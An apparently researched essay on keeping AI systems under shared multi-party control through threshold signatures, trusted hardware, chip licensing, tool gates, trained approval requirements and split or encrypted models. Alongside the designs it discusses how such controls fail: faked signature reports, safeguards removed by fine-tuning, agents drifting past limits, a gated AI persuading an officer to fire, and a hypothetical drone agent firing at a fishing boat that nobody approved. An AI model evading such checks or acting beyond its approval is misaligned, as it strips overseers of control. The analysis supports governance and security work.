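On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that a widely used elliptic-curve signature might fail within months because of AI's progress in mathematics. 胡 (2026) reports in *擅长数学的AI，能否成为“解密高手”*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say this without evidence. Lindell did not rule out a breakthrough, however, and recommended combining several algorithms as a long-term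 precaution.

In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to change their cryptography, citing recent discoveries that affected systems in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, cites a *New York Times* report that the problem lies in elliptic curves. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI reproduced it in November.

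How urgent this is depends on how expensive an attack is. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that attacks on 256-bit curves are expensive but feasible. Wang's evidence is that the NSA's interim advice falls back on a list of algorithms from 2015, when the agency dropped one such curve. This is speculation, but four of FROST's five versions use curves of about that size.

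Calculating the private key from the public key would be a worse attack on shared control than stealing a share. The attacker would not need any of the keyholders, and the public key is stored on every machine that checks signatures. A 5-of-5 rule would then give no more protection than a single signer.

The attack would not help anyone recover a secret from too few of Shamir's shares. But keyholders have to send each other numbers when they create or renew a key, and Wang notes that 256-bit curves have long been the default in web browsers and in messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp. An eavesdropper who recorded the keyholders' messages might be able to decrypt them later and collect enough numbers to rebuild the key. Keyholders who exchanged the numbers in person would avoid this.

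The NSA recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, ML-DSA, relies on problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Wang describes a quantum attack on module lattices, announced on 30 November, as "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on impractically large problems. The attack is therefore no immediate threat, but it gives some reason not to rely on lattices alone.

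Wang says that the elliptic-curve discovery does not affect RSA, an older type of signature, but a large quantum computer would break RSA too. Other signatures rely only on hash functions, which compute short digital fingerprints. Following Lindell's advice, designers could require every order to carry two threshold signatures based on different mathematics. A forger would then have to break both, but keyholders would have to look after two sets of shares.

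Standards are less advanced than the mathematics. FROST's specification came from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force and is explicitly not a standard. NIST published its final call for threshold schemes in January 2026, but it aimed to collect reference material for later recommendations. By November NIST had listed 60 preliminary submissions, including FROST, several threshold versions of ML-DSA and two hash-based schemes. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) had scheduled the full submissions for October, but NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines. NIST's notes on the type of signature FROST produces were still a 2022 draft.

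Brandão and Peralta also warn that NIST plans, by 2035, to disallow signatures vulnerable to quantum computers. A government that installed elliptic-curve keys in long-lived weapons would therefore have had to replace the keys eventually, even without the 2026 discovery.

### Capture and deadlock

Whichever scheme they use, designers have to choose how many keyholders there are (n) and how many must agree (k). Shamir points out that this choice sets how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block. Raising k forces an attacker to capture more keyholders, whether by theft, bribery or force, but it also means that fewer absences can halt everything.

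Suppose that in a given year each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that what happens to one keyholder doesn't affect the others. Nobody has measured these rates for heads of government, so the 10% is only illustrative. If k of n keyholders must agree, an attacker can authorize an order by capturing at least k of them, and legitimate use becomes impossible when at least n − k + 1 are unavailable.

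| Rule | Chance that an attacker can authorize | Chance that legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

For 3-of-5, the 0.9% is the chance that three, four or five keyholders fail: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856. The two columns match because authorizing and blocking each take three people. Shamir recommends this kind of bare majority, with n = 2k − 1, for keeping keys both safe and usable. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes capture more than 800 times less likely but deadlock almost 50 times more likely.

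Which failure matters more depends on what the key does. If it launches an attack, a deadlock may do much less harm than misuse. If it stops an attack, designers would want a low threshold. With a separate 2-of-5 key for stopping the system, the chance that an attacker could stop it without good reason would be 8%, but the chance that too few keyholders would be available to stop it when they should would be only about 0.05%.

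The risk of theft also grows over time. If thieves have a 10% chance each year of copying any given share, and the keyholders never renew their shares, the thieves have a 77% chance of getting enough shares to use a 3-of-5 key within ten years. Renewing every share once a year cuts that to about 8%, as long as shares copied before a renewal are useless after it.

All these figures depend heavily on the assumption that keyholders fail independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a single event that captures everyone, such as a flaw in the signing device they all use, and that each person's separate risk is lower, so their total stays at 10%. The chance of capture under 3-of-5 rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%. Under 5-of-5 it rises from 0.001% to just over 2%, about 2,000 times as high. Adding more keyholders with the same device would barely help, since the 2% would remain.

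A shared boss has a similar effect. If three of five keyholders will do whatever one minister says, anyone who controls the minister controls the key. An attacker with a 10% chance of capturing the minister then has a 10% chance of capturing the key, which is no better than having one keyholder. A network failure or a war can also make several keyholders unavailable at once. Having keyholders with different employers, countries and equipment can therefore matter more than having more of them.

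This arithmetic doesn't apply to keyholders who choose to conspire, because whether they would want to depends on their incentives and can't be described as a 10% chance.

### The nine founders of the Intelsat plan

Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", decrypting the model weights would take six of the nine founders' keys, so any four founders could block it. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the plan's other posting, names Shamir's scheme as one way to require six keys.

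Shamir's scheme can divide either the model's weights or a short key that encrypts them. Each share is as long as the secret, so dividing the weights would give every founder a file as large as the model. Six founders could rebuild the model from those files without anyone else's help. Encrypting the weights and dividing only the key takes less storage, but six founders would also need a copy of the encrypted file. If the only copy sat in an American data centre, the US could refuse to hand it over.

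Nine founders can form 84 groups of six, of which 28 don't include the US. The US would need three allies to block decryption. Its four intelligence partners could block decryption without the US, and so could the four chip-supply countries. The US and its intelligence partners together have five keys, so they would need at least one of the chip-supply countries to decrypt.

The voting rule distributes power differently from the key shares. Forethought lists releasing the weights among the major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. The US has 52% of the votes, so it can block a release by itself. Any six of the other founders could still decrypt the weights if they had the encrypted file. Doing so without the required vote would breach the agreement, but the cryptography would not prevent it.

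A group could also have enough keys to decrypt but too few votes for a major decision. If the other eight founders divided their 15% of the votes equally, the US and five of them would have enough keys but only about 61% of the votes. All nine founders together would have 67%, barely over the two thirds needed, so each founder could veto major decisions unless countries that joined later voted with the others.

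That calculation assumes that votes attached to unsold stakes count towards the total. If they did not, and only the founders had bought stakes, the US would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. It could then pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty, though not under the plan's main text, which also requires six founders to agree. The treaty would need to specify which total applies.

Weighted shares could make the distribution of key shares match the distribution of votes more closely. Suppose the project gave the US four shares and each of the other founders one, with a threshold of nine. The other eight founders would hold eight shares in total, so they could not decrypt the model weights without the US, and the US would still need five of them. But if the US left the project, it could permanently deny its former partners access to the model weights.

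If each founder had an independent 10% chance of capture or absence, a 6-of-9 rule would give about a 0.006% chance of capture and a 0.8% chance of deadlock. But five of the founders already share intelligence, so one spy or one flaw in a shared system might expose several keys at once. Most of the nine are also military allies of the US, the country the encryption is meant to restrain, and if the US pressured one of them, it could easily pressure the others too.

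## Making the AI system depend on the keys

A threshold signature is just a number, so it constrains an AI system only if some hardware or software checks for it and will not act without it. Designers could put this check in the hardware that unlocks the model weights, in the chips that run the model, or between the model and its tools. They could also train the model to make the check itself.

### Unlocking the weights inside trusted hardware

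MacAskill's plan left open how a country could host a model without being able to copy the weights once they are decrypted. One answer is to decrypt them only inside trusted hardware. The keyholders then need evidence that their shares are going to such hardware, and that it is running the program they agreed on. They can get this from an attestation, a signed statement that includes a digital fingerprint of the program the hardware has loaded. The signing key is stored in the hardware.

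*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that combines attestation with secret sharing. Several servers each hold one share of a private key. An operator starts the approved program in trusted hardware, which produces an attestation. Each server checks the attestation and sends its encrypted share only if the fingerprint matches the approved program's. Once enough shares arrive, the program rebuilds the key in memory that loses its contents when the power is cut, and uses the key to decrypt the data.

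In EigenAI, the data are users' requests and the AI's answers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure for model weights, though with a single owner. The hardware creates a key pair and includes the public key in the attestation, and the developer then sends an encrypted model that only that hardware can decrypt. A scheme for shared control would combine the two designs, using encrypted weights, an attestation and k shares to produce a running model.

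EigenAI's servers release their shares automatically to any hardware that passes the check. In a political scheme, the keyholders would also have to approve the release, and they would have to do so again at every restart because the key disappears when the power goes off. A large service restarts machines all the time, so keyholders might let their devices approve these requests automatically. Nobody would then be deciding whether the program should run, although the scheme would still check which program it was.

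Keyholders who distrust each other can each set their own conditions. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a client wants to use a small set of extra weights that someone else owns. The client and the owner each send the hardware a fresh random number, which must appear in the attestation, so the operator cannot reuse an old attestation. Each also applies its own list of acceptable machines and programs. The owner sends the decryption key only if the attestation is genuine, the machine and program are on the owner's list, and the attestation belongs to that particular connection. Rival governments could do the same without appointing a common inspector.

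This arrangement controls who can start the model and with which program, but not what anyone asks the model to do. If the approved program accepts every request from the host country's army, keyholders who agree to unlock the weights are agreeing to all those requests in advance. They could instead insist on a program that checks each order for signatures. The arrangement also fails if the owner of the hardware can break into it, or if the developer kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from training.

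### Chips that stop without a licence

Model locking is meant to prevent the developer from having such a copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights during training, before they leave the chip. The developer can train and test the model but needs a key from an oversight body to release it elsewhere. Several parties could hold that key jointly. But the developer can still run the model on the chips that trained it, so model locking does not stop the developer from misusing it.

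Offline licensing can stop the developer too, because it shuts down the chips whatever model they are running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares a licence to a temporary password that allows a chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip checks that the licence is genuine and counts the operations. When they run out, it shuts down or slows down until it gets a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND design in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. The operator can bring licences to the chip on a physical device, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

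James Petrie estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that some existing chips could support licensing within a year by changing their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. The chips would need to check that firmware is genuine, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie acknowledged that attackers with expensive equipment might defeat this form of licensing, though probably not on thousands of chips at once.

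Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to make it depend on a licence that runs out. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal to stop, but blocking a new licence would only make the chip stop sooner.

Any blocking group can switch off the chips by refusing to sign the next licence. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need signatures from one government, a majority of governments or all of them. With a threshold signature, the chip could check any of these licences against a single public key.

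Buterin's weekly signatures would work on every chip in the scheme, so nobody could single out one user. With licences for individual chips, governments could shut down the machines of a general who had started a coup and leave hospitals running, but they could also cut off a rival for commercial reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the main objection to switching off chips remotely, and as political rather than technical. Many states would not accept one authority having that much leverage over them.

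Chips also have very little information about what they are being used for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, where the calculations look the same whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A three-month licence therefore covers everything the operator does in those three months. Licensing also has no effect on older chips that lack the mechanism.

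### Who would sign changes to the chips' rules

In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which would let chips enforce more detailed rules. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that went in and out of the chip. It could, for example, block a very large training run unless several governments had signed their approval of that run. It could also encrypt weights so that only certain other chips could use them.

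Somebody would need the power to update the rules as AI changed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a short program that accepts new firmware once k different authorized signers have signed it. Small adjustments within a set range could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update could also change k or the list of signers, so k signers acting together could remove the others.

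*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving this power to a few major states or blocs, all of which would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after, for example, three months, to make sure everyone installed the next one. If the states could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one.

Unanimity protects each state from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the government least worried about a danger decide whether the rules address it. The extension exists because one state could otherwise threaten to let every chip lock down. If a single state could grant the extension, however, then after all the states had agreed on stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep running a hidden data centre under them. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only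 three signatories, any two can still coerce the third by refusing to extend.

The alternative is a k-of-n vote on the rules themselves, perhaps with more votes for some countries. A large enough majority could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. According to the paper, major states would probably demand enough votes to block changes on their own, which would bring the system close to requiring unanimity again.

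No finished flexHEG product exists. Petrie and Aarne hoped that data centres could start using flexHEGs by 2027. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says that no flexHEG project is now active. Counting from early 2026, it estimates that chips able to resist attacks by states could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 if the work had ample money and chipmakers cooperated. It does not expect those conditions to be met.

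### A gate between the AI and its tools

A model can do little in the outside world without tools, such as a connection to a bank account, a computer network or a drone. Designers could therefore leave the model and its chips unchanged and put a gate in front of the tools. The gate would receive the AI's proposed action and a signed order, and would pass a command to the tool only if the signatures were valid and the order covered the action.

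*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, September 2026) tested signature counting. In this system, an AI agent halts when monitoring shows its behaviour has drifted too far. The agent can resume only if an authorized person signs a record containing evidence about its state, the decision, the reason and the scope of the permission. For important decisions, the system can require several people to sign the same record.

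The experiment used three registered signers, called Alice, Bob and Carol, and seven scenarios with 1,000 events each.

| Signatures submitted | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | Accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice | 2 | Rejected: too few |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | Rejected: too few |
| Alice, and a forgery of Bob's | 2 | Rejected: invalid signature |
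| Alice, twice | 2 | Rejected: duplicate signer |

All 7,000 events had the expected result. This shows that the program counts signatures correctly, which is necessary but unsurprising. No AI model took part, so the experiment is not evidence that a model would obey the outcome. The signatures also restarted a halted agent rather than releasing individual orders to tools or weapons. Fernandez describes the signed record as "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". It proves who approved an action but does not prevent a keyholder from approving a terrible one.

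In another test, Fernandez submitted one genuine approval 1,000 times within the five minutes for which it was valid. A version of the program that checked only the signature and the time accepted all 1,000 submissions, while a version that also recorded the approval's unique number accepted only one. If a gate for weapons didn't record that number, approval for one strike could be reused to authorize a thousand.

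The gate's location also matters. If it is a separate computer, anyone who can connect the drones to a different computer can bypass it. Each drone could instead check the signatures itself, but it would then need a reliable clock, a record of used orders and an up-to-date list of keys. Wherever it is, the gate controls only the tools behind it, so an AI system that it stops from firing a weapon may still be able to persuade an officer to fire one.

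### A model trained to wait for approval

Developers could also train the model itself to refuse important orders until several people have approved them, as Forethought suggests for sensitive AI research. The model would receive an instruction along with some indication that people have approved it, then comply or refuse according to what it has learned to do in such situations.

A language model trained to require the keyholders' signatures may still act without them. It cannot reliably verify a digital signature by reading it, so a separate program would have to check the signature and report the result. Anyone who could write to the model's input could then fake that report. Fine-tuning could also remove the model's habit of requiring signatures, as it can other safeguards.

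Learned behaviour can also change during use. In another part of the paper, Fernandez had six openly available models choose tools over 500 steps, under instructions that included an escalation procedure. All but the largest drifted past the limit Fernandez had set, after an average of 151 to 264 steps depending on the model. The models were small and the experiment did not measure refusals, but it illustrates why designers can't assume that a model will behave the same way at step 400 as at step 1.

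Unlike the other methods, training can let a model take account of what an order means. A gate can check that an order has three signatures and names a permitted drone, but it can't tell a rescue from a raid. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a hypothetical drone whose model understands the difference between attack and defence. Other countries could verify that the model had been trained to refuse attacks. The paper counts this among its most speculative ideas and concedes that the distinction is unclear in some cases, such as a strike on an enemy's weapons inside the enemy's own territory. A trained refusal is therefore most useful behind a gate, where the model might refuse an unlawful order that three keyholders had signed.

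### One order under a 3-of-5 rule

Suppose a country expects armed boats to lay mines in its main harbour. An AI agent runs the navy's patrol drones, and five officials hold keys under a 3-of-5 rule. The keyholders unlocked the model's weights weeks ago, and the chips are licensed until the end of the quarter, but neither approval was specific to the harbour.

On Sunday evening a commander drafts an order to keep armed boats out of the harbour from 06:00 on Monday until 06:00 on Wednesday. The order has a unique number and lists the drones the agent may use. The commander's software converts the order to a standard format, so that all five keyholders sign the same string of characters, and sends it to them.

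Two keyholders sign within ten minutes. A third asks how the agent will recognise an armed boat, gets an answer and signs half an hour later. The other two do not reply. The gate finds three valid signatures from different people on its list, confirms that nobody has used the order's number before, and gives the agent access to the drones from 06:00 on Monday.

The agent starts reading radar data, checking ships against the port's records and sending drones to look at the ones it cannot identify. On Monday night, a fishing boat without lights ignores a warning from a drone's loudspeaker. The agent jams the boat's radio, then orders another drone to fire at the boat's engine.

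The gate passes the command because the drone is on the list, the boat is in the harbour and the order is still valid. All the signatures are genuine, but the keyholders approved only a goal, and the agent chose the thousands of steps for reaching it. Nobody approved firing at that boat, and the third keyholder might have refused if asked.

The five keyholders could not approve each step. If the agent takes 20,000 steps in the two days and each needs three signatures, they have to provide 60,000 signatures, or 12,000 each. At 30 seconds per signature, each keyholder would need 100 hours, but the operation lasts only 48 hours.

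The keyholders also couldn't have approved a complete plan beforehand. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar choice for chips, where a developer could declare a whole computation in advance or declare each operation as it happens. Declaring it in advance works only if the course of the computation doesn't depend on the data. An agent guarding a harbour has to react to boats, so its plan would soon be out of date.

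### Limiting what an approval covers

Designers can narrow the gap by sorting actions into categories. The harbour order could let the agent read radar and move drones freely but require three new signatures before it fires. If only 40 of the 20,000 steps involve force, the keyholders can consider each one. But if collecting the signatures takes five minutes, a boat travelling at 30 knots covers more than four and a half kilometres in that time. At least three keyholders also have to be reachable day and night.

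To enforce categories, the gate needs definitions that a program can apply. In Fernandez's system, the scope of an approval is free text, which a simple program cannot interpret. Fernandez suggests that designers could replace the free text with a fixed vocabulary and limit which categories each person may sign for. Even then, steps that look harmless can cause harm in combination. Looking up addresses, checking cameras and sending messages might each need no approval, but an AI system could combine them to tell a death squad where to go.

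A budget limits the quantities an order allows, such as 30 drones, ten warning shots and a fixed amount of computing. This caps the damage if the keyholders make a mistake or someone deceives them. When several copies of an agent work at once, they must share one budget, or each copy could use the full amount. Checking a shared counter before every action causes delays, especially if the drones have poor radio contact. Dividing the budget among the drones avoids these delays, but one drone may then run out while another has plenty left. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a related weakness in limits on training, which a developer might evade by splitting a large run into many small ones. Budgets are also a crude measure of harm, since a single shot can kill a president.

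Time limits give the keyholders a chance to reconsider. If the harbour order lasted six hours at a time, it would need eight approvals over the two days, or 24 signatures. If the operation went wrong, the keyholders could end it within six hours by not renewing the order, without anyone having to get a message through to the drones. Under a 3-of-5 rule, however, one keyholder who changed their mind could not end it alone, because it would take three to block the renewal.

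Petrie and Aarne describe the same trade-off for chip licences. A three-month licence lets an operator ignore new rules for up to three months, but renewing licences very frequently is a burden. Weapon designers also have to decide what happens when permission runs out mid-action. A drone that turns back may leave a ship undefended, and one that carries on is acting without approval.

Logs delay the agent least, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read them. The gate can record every action and link each entry to the one before it, so that later changes can be detected. Fernandez altered, deleted, reordered or forged entries in such a log in 500 trials, and the program detected every attempt. But the protection depends on a secret key, and anyone who has the key could rewrite the log.

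The keyholders could read the log before deciding whether to renew the order, though this wouldn't undo the shot at the fishing boat. At an even pace, the agent would produce 2,500 entries every six hours, which would take a keyholder about three and a half hours to read at five seconds each. Most keyholders would probably read a sample or ask another AI system for a summary, in which case they would have to trust that system too.

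## Dividing the model itself

Trusted hardware keeps the model weights from the machine's owner, but the machine still contains the whole model, so anyone who breaks in gets all of it. A stronger approach is to divide the model among the keyholders so that a working copy never exists in one place. Each part would be useless alone, and the model could not produce any output unless the other keyholders' computers took part. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists "shared model governance" among the field's unsolved security problems.

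Engineers could give each party different layers of the model, have the parties compute on secret-shared numbers, or encrypt the weights and run the model without decrypting them. Splitting the layers adds little computation, but nobody knows how secure it is. The two cryptographic methods offer much stronger security guarantees but are far too slow for the largest models.

### Splitting by layers

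A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes the results to the next. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and four colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed giving different layers to different parties.

In their example, Alice has the first layer and Bob has the rest. To use the model, Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to Bob, who runs them through his layers to get the answer. During training, Bob also measures the error in the answer and sends Alice the corrections she needs to adjust her layer. Neither ever has the whole model, and either can stop it by refusing to take part.

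Bob's obvious attack is to replace Alice's layer. He fills the gap with random numbers and trains the model again, starting from the layers he already has. Martic and colleagues call this model completion, and they define its hardness as a ratio:

hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of training to that same performance

The numerator is the average amount of training Bob needs with the most efficient retraining method available. A hardness of 1 means that Bob's layers save him no training, and a hardness near 0 means that he can replace Alice after very little. Suppose the original training took 10 days to achieve 80% of its eventual improvement and 100 days to achieve all of it. With a hardness of 0.4 at both levels, Bob would need 4 days for the weaker version and 40 days for the full one.

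Martic and colleagues measured this on five systems. AlexNet and ResNet50 classified photographs, A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA learned 28 tasks in a simulated 3D world. After training each system, they erased one part, usually a single layer, and retrained. They tried up to four retraining methods, such as retraining everything or freezing the surviving layers and training only the missing one. Retraining everything usually worked best.

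Restoring full performance took about 40% of the original amount of training in many settings. Partial performance often took far less, and someone planning a coup might be satisfied with a slightly worse model. ResNet50 was much easier than AlexNet to restore to 50% or 80% performance. It has skip connections, which carry numbers past a group of layers and add them back in afterwards, so what the network has learned is less concentrated in any one layer. Modern language models also have skip connections, so they may be closer to ResNet50 in this respect.

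The size of the missing part made little difference, so a keyholder does not gain a stronger veto by holding more of the weights. The position of the missing part sometimes mattered more. In A3C, the early layers were harder to replace than the later ones. A group dividing a model would first have to test how hard each part is to replace, or some members might receive a veto that the others could easily get around.

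The game-playing systems were harder to restore than the image classifiers, because a player with a missing layer plays badly and so generates little useful experience to learn from. Restoring Rainbow became much easier when the researchers let it learn from the trained player's stored games. A keyholder who had recorded the model at work might have a similar advantage.

### Why 40% is an upper bound

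The definition uses the fastest possible retraining method, but Martic and colleagues could try only a few methods and thought it likely that much faster ones existed. Further experiments of this kind could lower the figure by finding a better method, but they could not raise it.

They also noted that an attacker might have saved earlier activations. Bob receives Alice's activations every time they use the model, so if he also knows the inputs, he has a growing collection of examples of what her layer does. If the layer only multiplied 1,000 input numbers by fixed weights and added up the results, 1,000 sufficiently varied examples would let him solve for every weight with ordinary algebra, without retraining anything.

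Even if the true figure were 40%, the cost would mainly deter people who could not afford it. A government that had helped pay for one training run could probably pay for 40% of another.

Splitting also requires every party to take part, so a 3-of-5 rule would need duplicate pieces, much like the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. The designers could cut the model into ten pieces, one for each possible pair of keyholders, and give each piece to the three people outside that pair. Any three keyholders would then have all ten pieces, but any two would have nine and need to rebuild only one.

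### Later work on language models

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets a higher standard. It describes a model that many participants train together and can run only together. No group should be able to extract a usable copy with less computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch, which corresponds to a hardness of 1. The motive is commercial, since contributors can't charge for a model that anyone can copy. Participants would receive rights to use the model in proportion to the computing power they supplied. If governments shared a model under that rule, the richest would get the most access.

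*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) tests a way of doing this on language models with billions of weights. An attacker might leave and rejoin the group to collect a different piece each time, so the system keeps changing the pieces to stop those from different times fitting together, much as keyholders can renew Shamir shares. Up to 10,000 changes did not affect the model's performance. Training mismatched pieces to work together took about as many resources as training a new model.

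That is much better protection than 40%, but against a different attack. Keyholders who pool their pieces at the same moment have pieces that fit together, and if they lack only one, they are in Bob's position. Other schemes that rely on dividing or disguising a model have already failed. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites recent attacks that recovered weights despite a shuffling defence, and others that reconstructed users' inputs from the activations of split models.

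### Calculating with shares

Secure multi-party computation avoids the retraining problem because each party's part of the model looks like random numbers. The parties split every weight into shares that add up to it, and calculate with the shares. Arithmetic in this example is again modulo 17.

| Number | Alice's share | Bob's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, x | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Input, y | 6 | 16 | 5 |
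| Random number, a | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Random number, b | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Their product, c | 9 | 16 | 8 |

To add x and y, each party adds its own two shares. Alice gets 19, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17, and Bob gets 23, which leaves 6. The remainders add up to 8, the correct answer, and Alice and Bob computed them without exchanging any messages.

Multiplication needs cooperation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EncFormer*, describe the standard method, which uses the last three rows of the table. These are called a Beaver triple, and the parties receive their shares of it in advance. Alice and Bob each subtract their share of a from their share of x, and their share of b from their share of y, and announce the results. Both then know that x − a = 1 and y − b = 1. This does not reveal x or y, because neither party knows a or b. They can now use the identity

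x × y = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)

Each party works out the first three terms from its own shares, and Alice alone adds the last. Alice gets 9 + 11 + 5 + 1 = 26, which leaves 9. Bob gets 16 + 10 + 14 = 40, which leaves 6. Together they have shares of 15, which is 3 × 5. If Bob had refused to announce his numbers, Alice could not have finished.

If the parties held Shamir's shares instead, any three of five could run the model. Either way, the parties can do many multiplications at once, but a multiplication that depends on an earlier result needs another round of messages. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. Other operations, such as comparing two numbers, need longer procedures.

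In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) report some of the best recent speeds for two parties with one graphics processor each. They tested BERT-large, a 2018 model with about 340 million weights. One pass over 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 3.0 seconds and generated 2.4 GB of traffic. It also used about 37 GB of key material, including the triples, which the parties must prepare afresh for every pass. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, a pass over 64 tokens took 10.6 seconds and used 160 GB of key material.

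Distance would slow this down. Ma and colleagues estimate that BERT-large would take 23 seconds over a fast connection with a delay of four milliseconds. Their figures imply about 2,200 rounds of messages. Between continents, where a round trip might take 100 milliseconds, the parties would spend more than three and a half minutes just waiting for messages.

Someone also has to prepare the key material, and Ma and colleagues assume a trusted dealer does this. A dealer who knows a and intercepts x − a can work out x, and could recover the whole model in the same way. The parties can prepare triples together without a dealer, but this takes more computation and communication.

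### Running an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original numbers, sometimes with a small error. The computer can chain only a limited number of multiplications before it has to run a slow refreshing step. To run a language model this way, it also has to replace some of the model's operations with approximations built from addition and multiplication.

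With a joint decryption key like the one in Narasimhan's packages, every party computes a partial decryption of the result, and one of them combines these into the answer. Governments could encrypt a model's weights under such a key and let a data centre in any country run the model. The data centre would produce only encrypted answers, which nobody could read until every government had contributed its partial decryption.

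The governments would need to know what they were decrypting. Encrypted weights look much like encrypted answers, so a dishonest data centre could submit pieces of the model in place of answers and gradually collect the whole model. To prevent this, the data centre would have to prove that each submission came from running the model on an approved request.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their open-source system Themis to run Llama 3 8B on an encrypted 128-token input with one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. The run took 366.4 seconds, down from 1,651.9 with an earlier way of arranging the data. They report only one check of the encrypted run's output, in which three repetitions on a single input all predicted the expected next token.

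In their experiment, the user alone had the decryption key and the server had the unencrypted weights, so control was not shared. Encrypting the weights would make the calculation even slower. After the first layer, the computer would multiply encrypted weights by encrypted activations, which generally takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

### The gap with ordinary speeds

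Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models under cryptographic protection. The largest model anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while the largest public models had about a trillion. One system ran a model with 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of it. Using that approach for shared control would again raise Bob's question of how easily someone could rebuild the hidden part.

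Without encryption, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so with existing cryptographic methods by extrapolating from smaller models:

| Method | Time per token, 70 billion weights | Time per token, 405 billion weights | Traffic per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | 2 minutes, plus preparation | 6 minutes, plus preparation | 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of key material |
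| Three servers | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours | 21 GB |
| Two parties combining both techniques | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 18 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 requests at once | 8 minutes | 44 minutes | Not estimated |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request | 4 hours | 23 hours | Not estimated |

These figures are rough because a 405-billion-parameter model is about 31 times the size of the largest model measured. But ordinary speeds are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster, so the gap would remain large even if the estimates were moderately wrong. At two minutes per token, a 500-token answer would take almost 17 hours. The harbour agent's 20,000 steps would take nearly four weeks even if each needed only one token, but its whole operation lasted two days.

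At present, the cryptographic methods suit only small models. For example, keyholders might jointly run a model the size of BERT-large to sort orders into categories, while the main model runs in trusted hardware, which avoids this overhead.

### When the parties are rivals

Most of this research aims to let people use a company's model without showing the company their data. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems also protect the model, usually by hiding a company's weights from its customers. But the company still has the weights, which nobody should have under shared control.

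Whoever trains the model will have a complete copy unless the training is also divided. Martic and colleagues ruled out both cryptographic methods for training large networks because of their overhead, and the 2026 speeds are only for running finished models. A developer could train the model normally, divide the weights and promise to delete the original, but could not prove that no copy remained. Splitting by layers avoids this problem because the parties can train their own pieces from the start.

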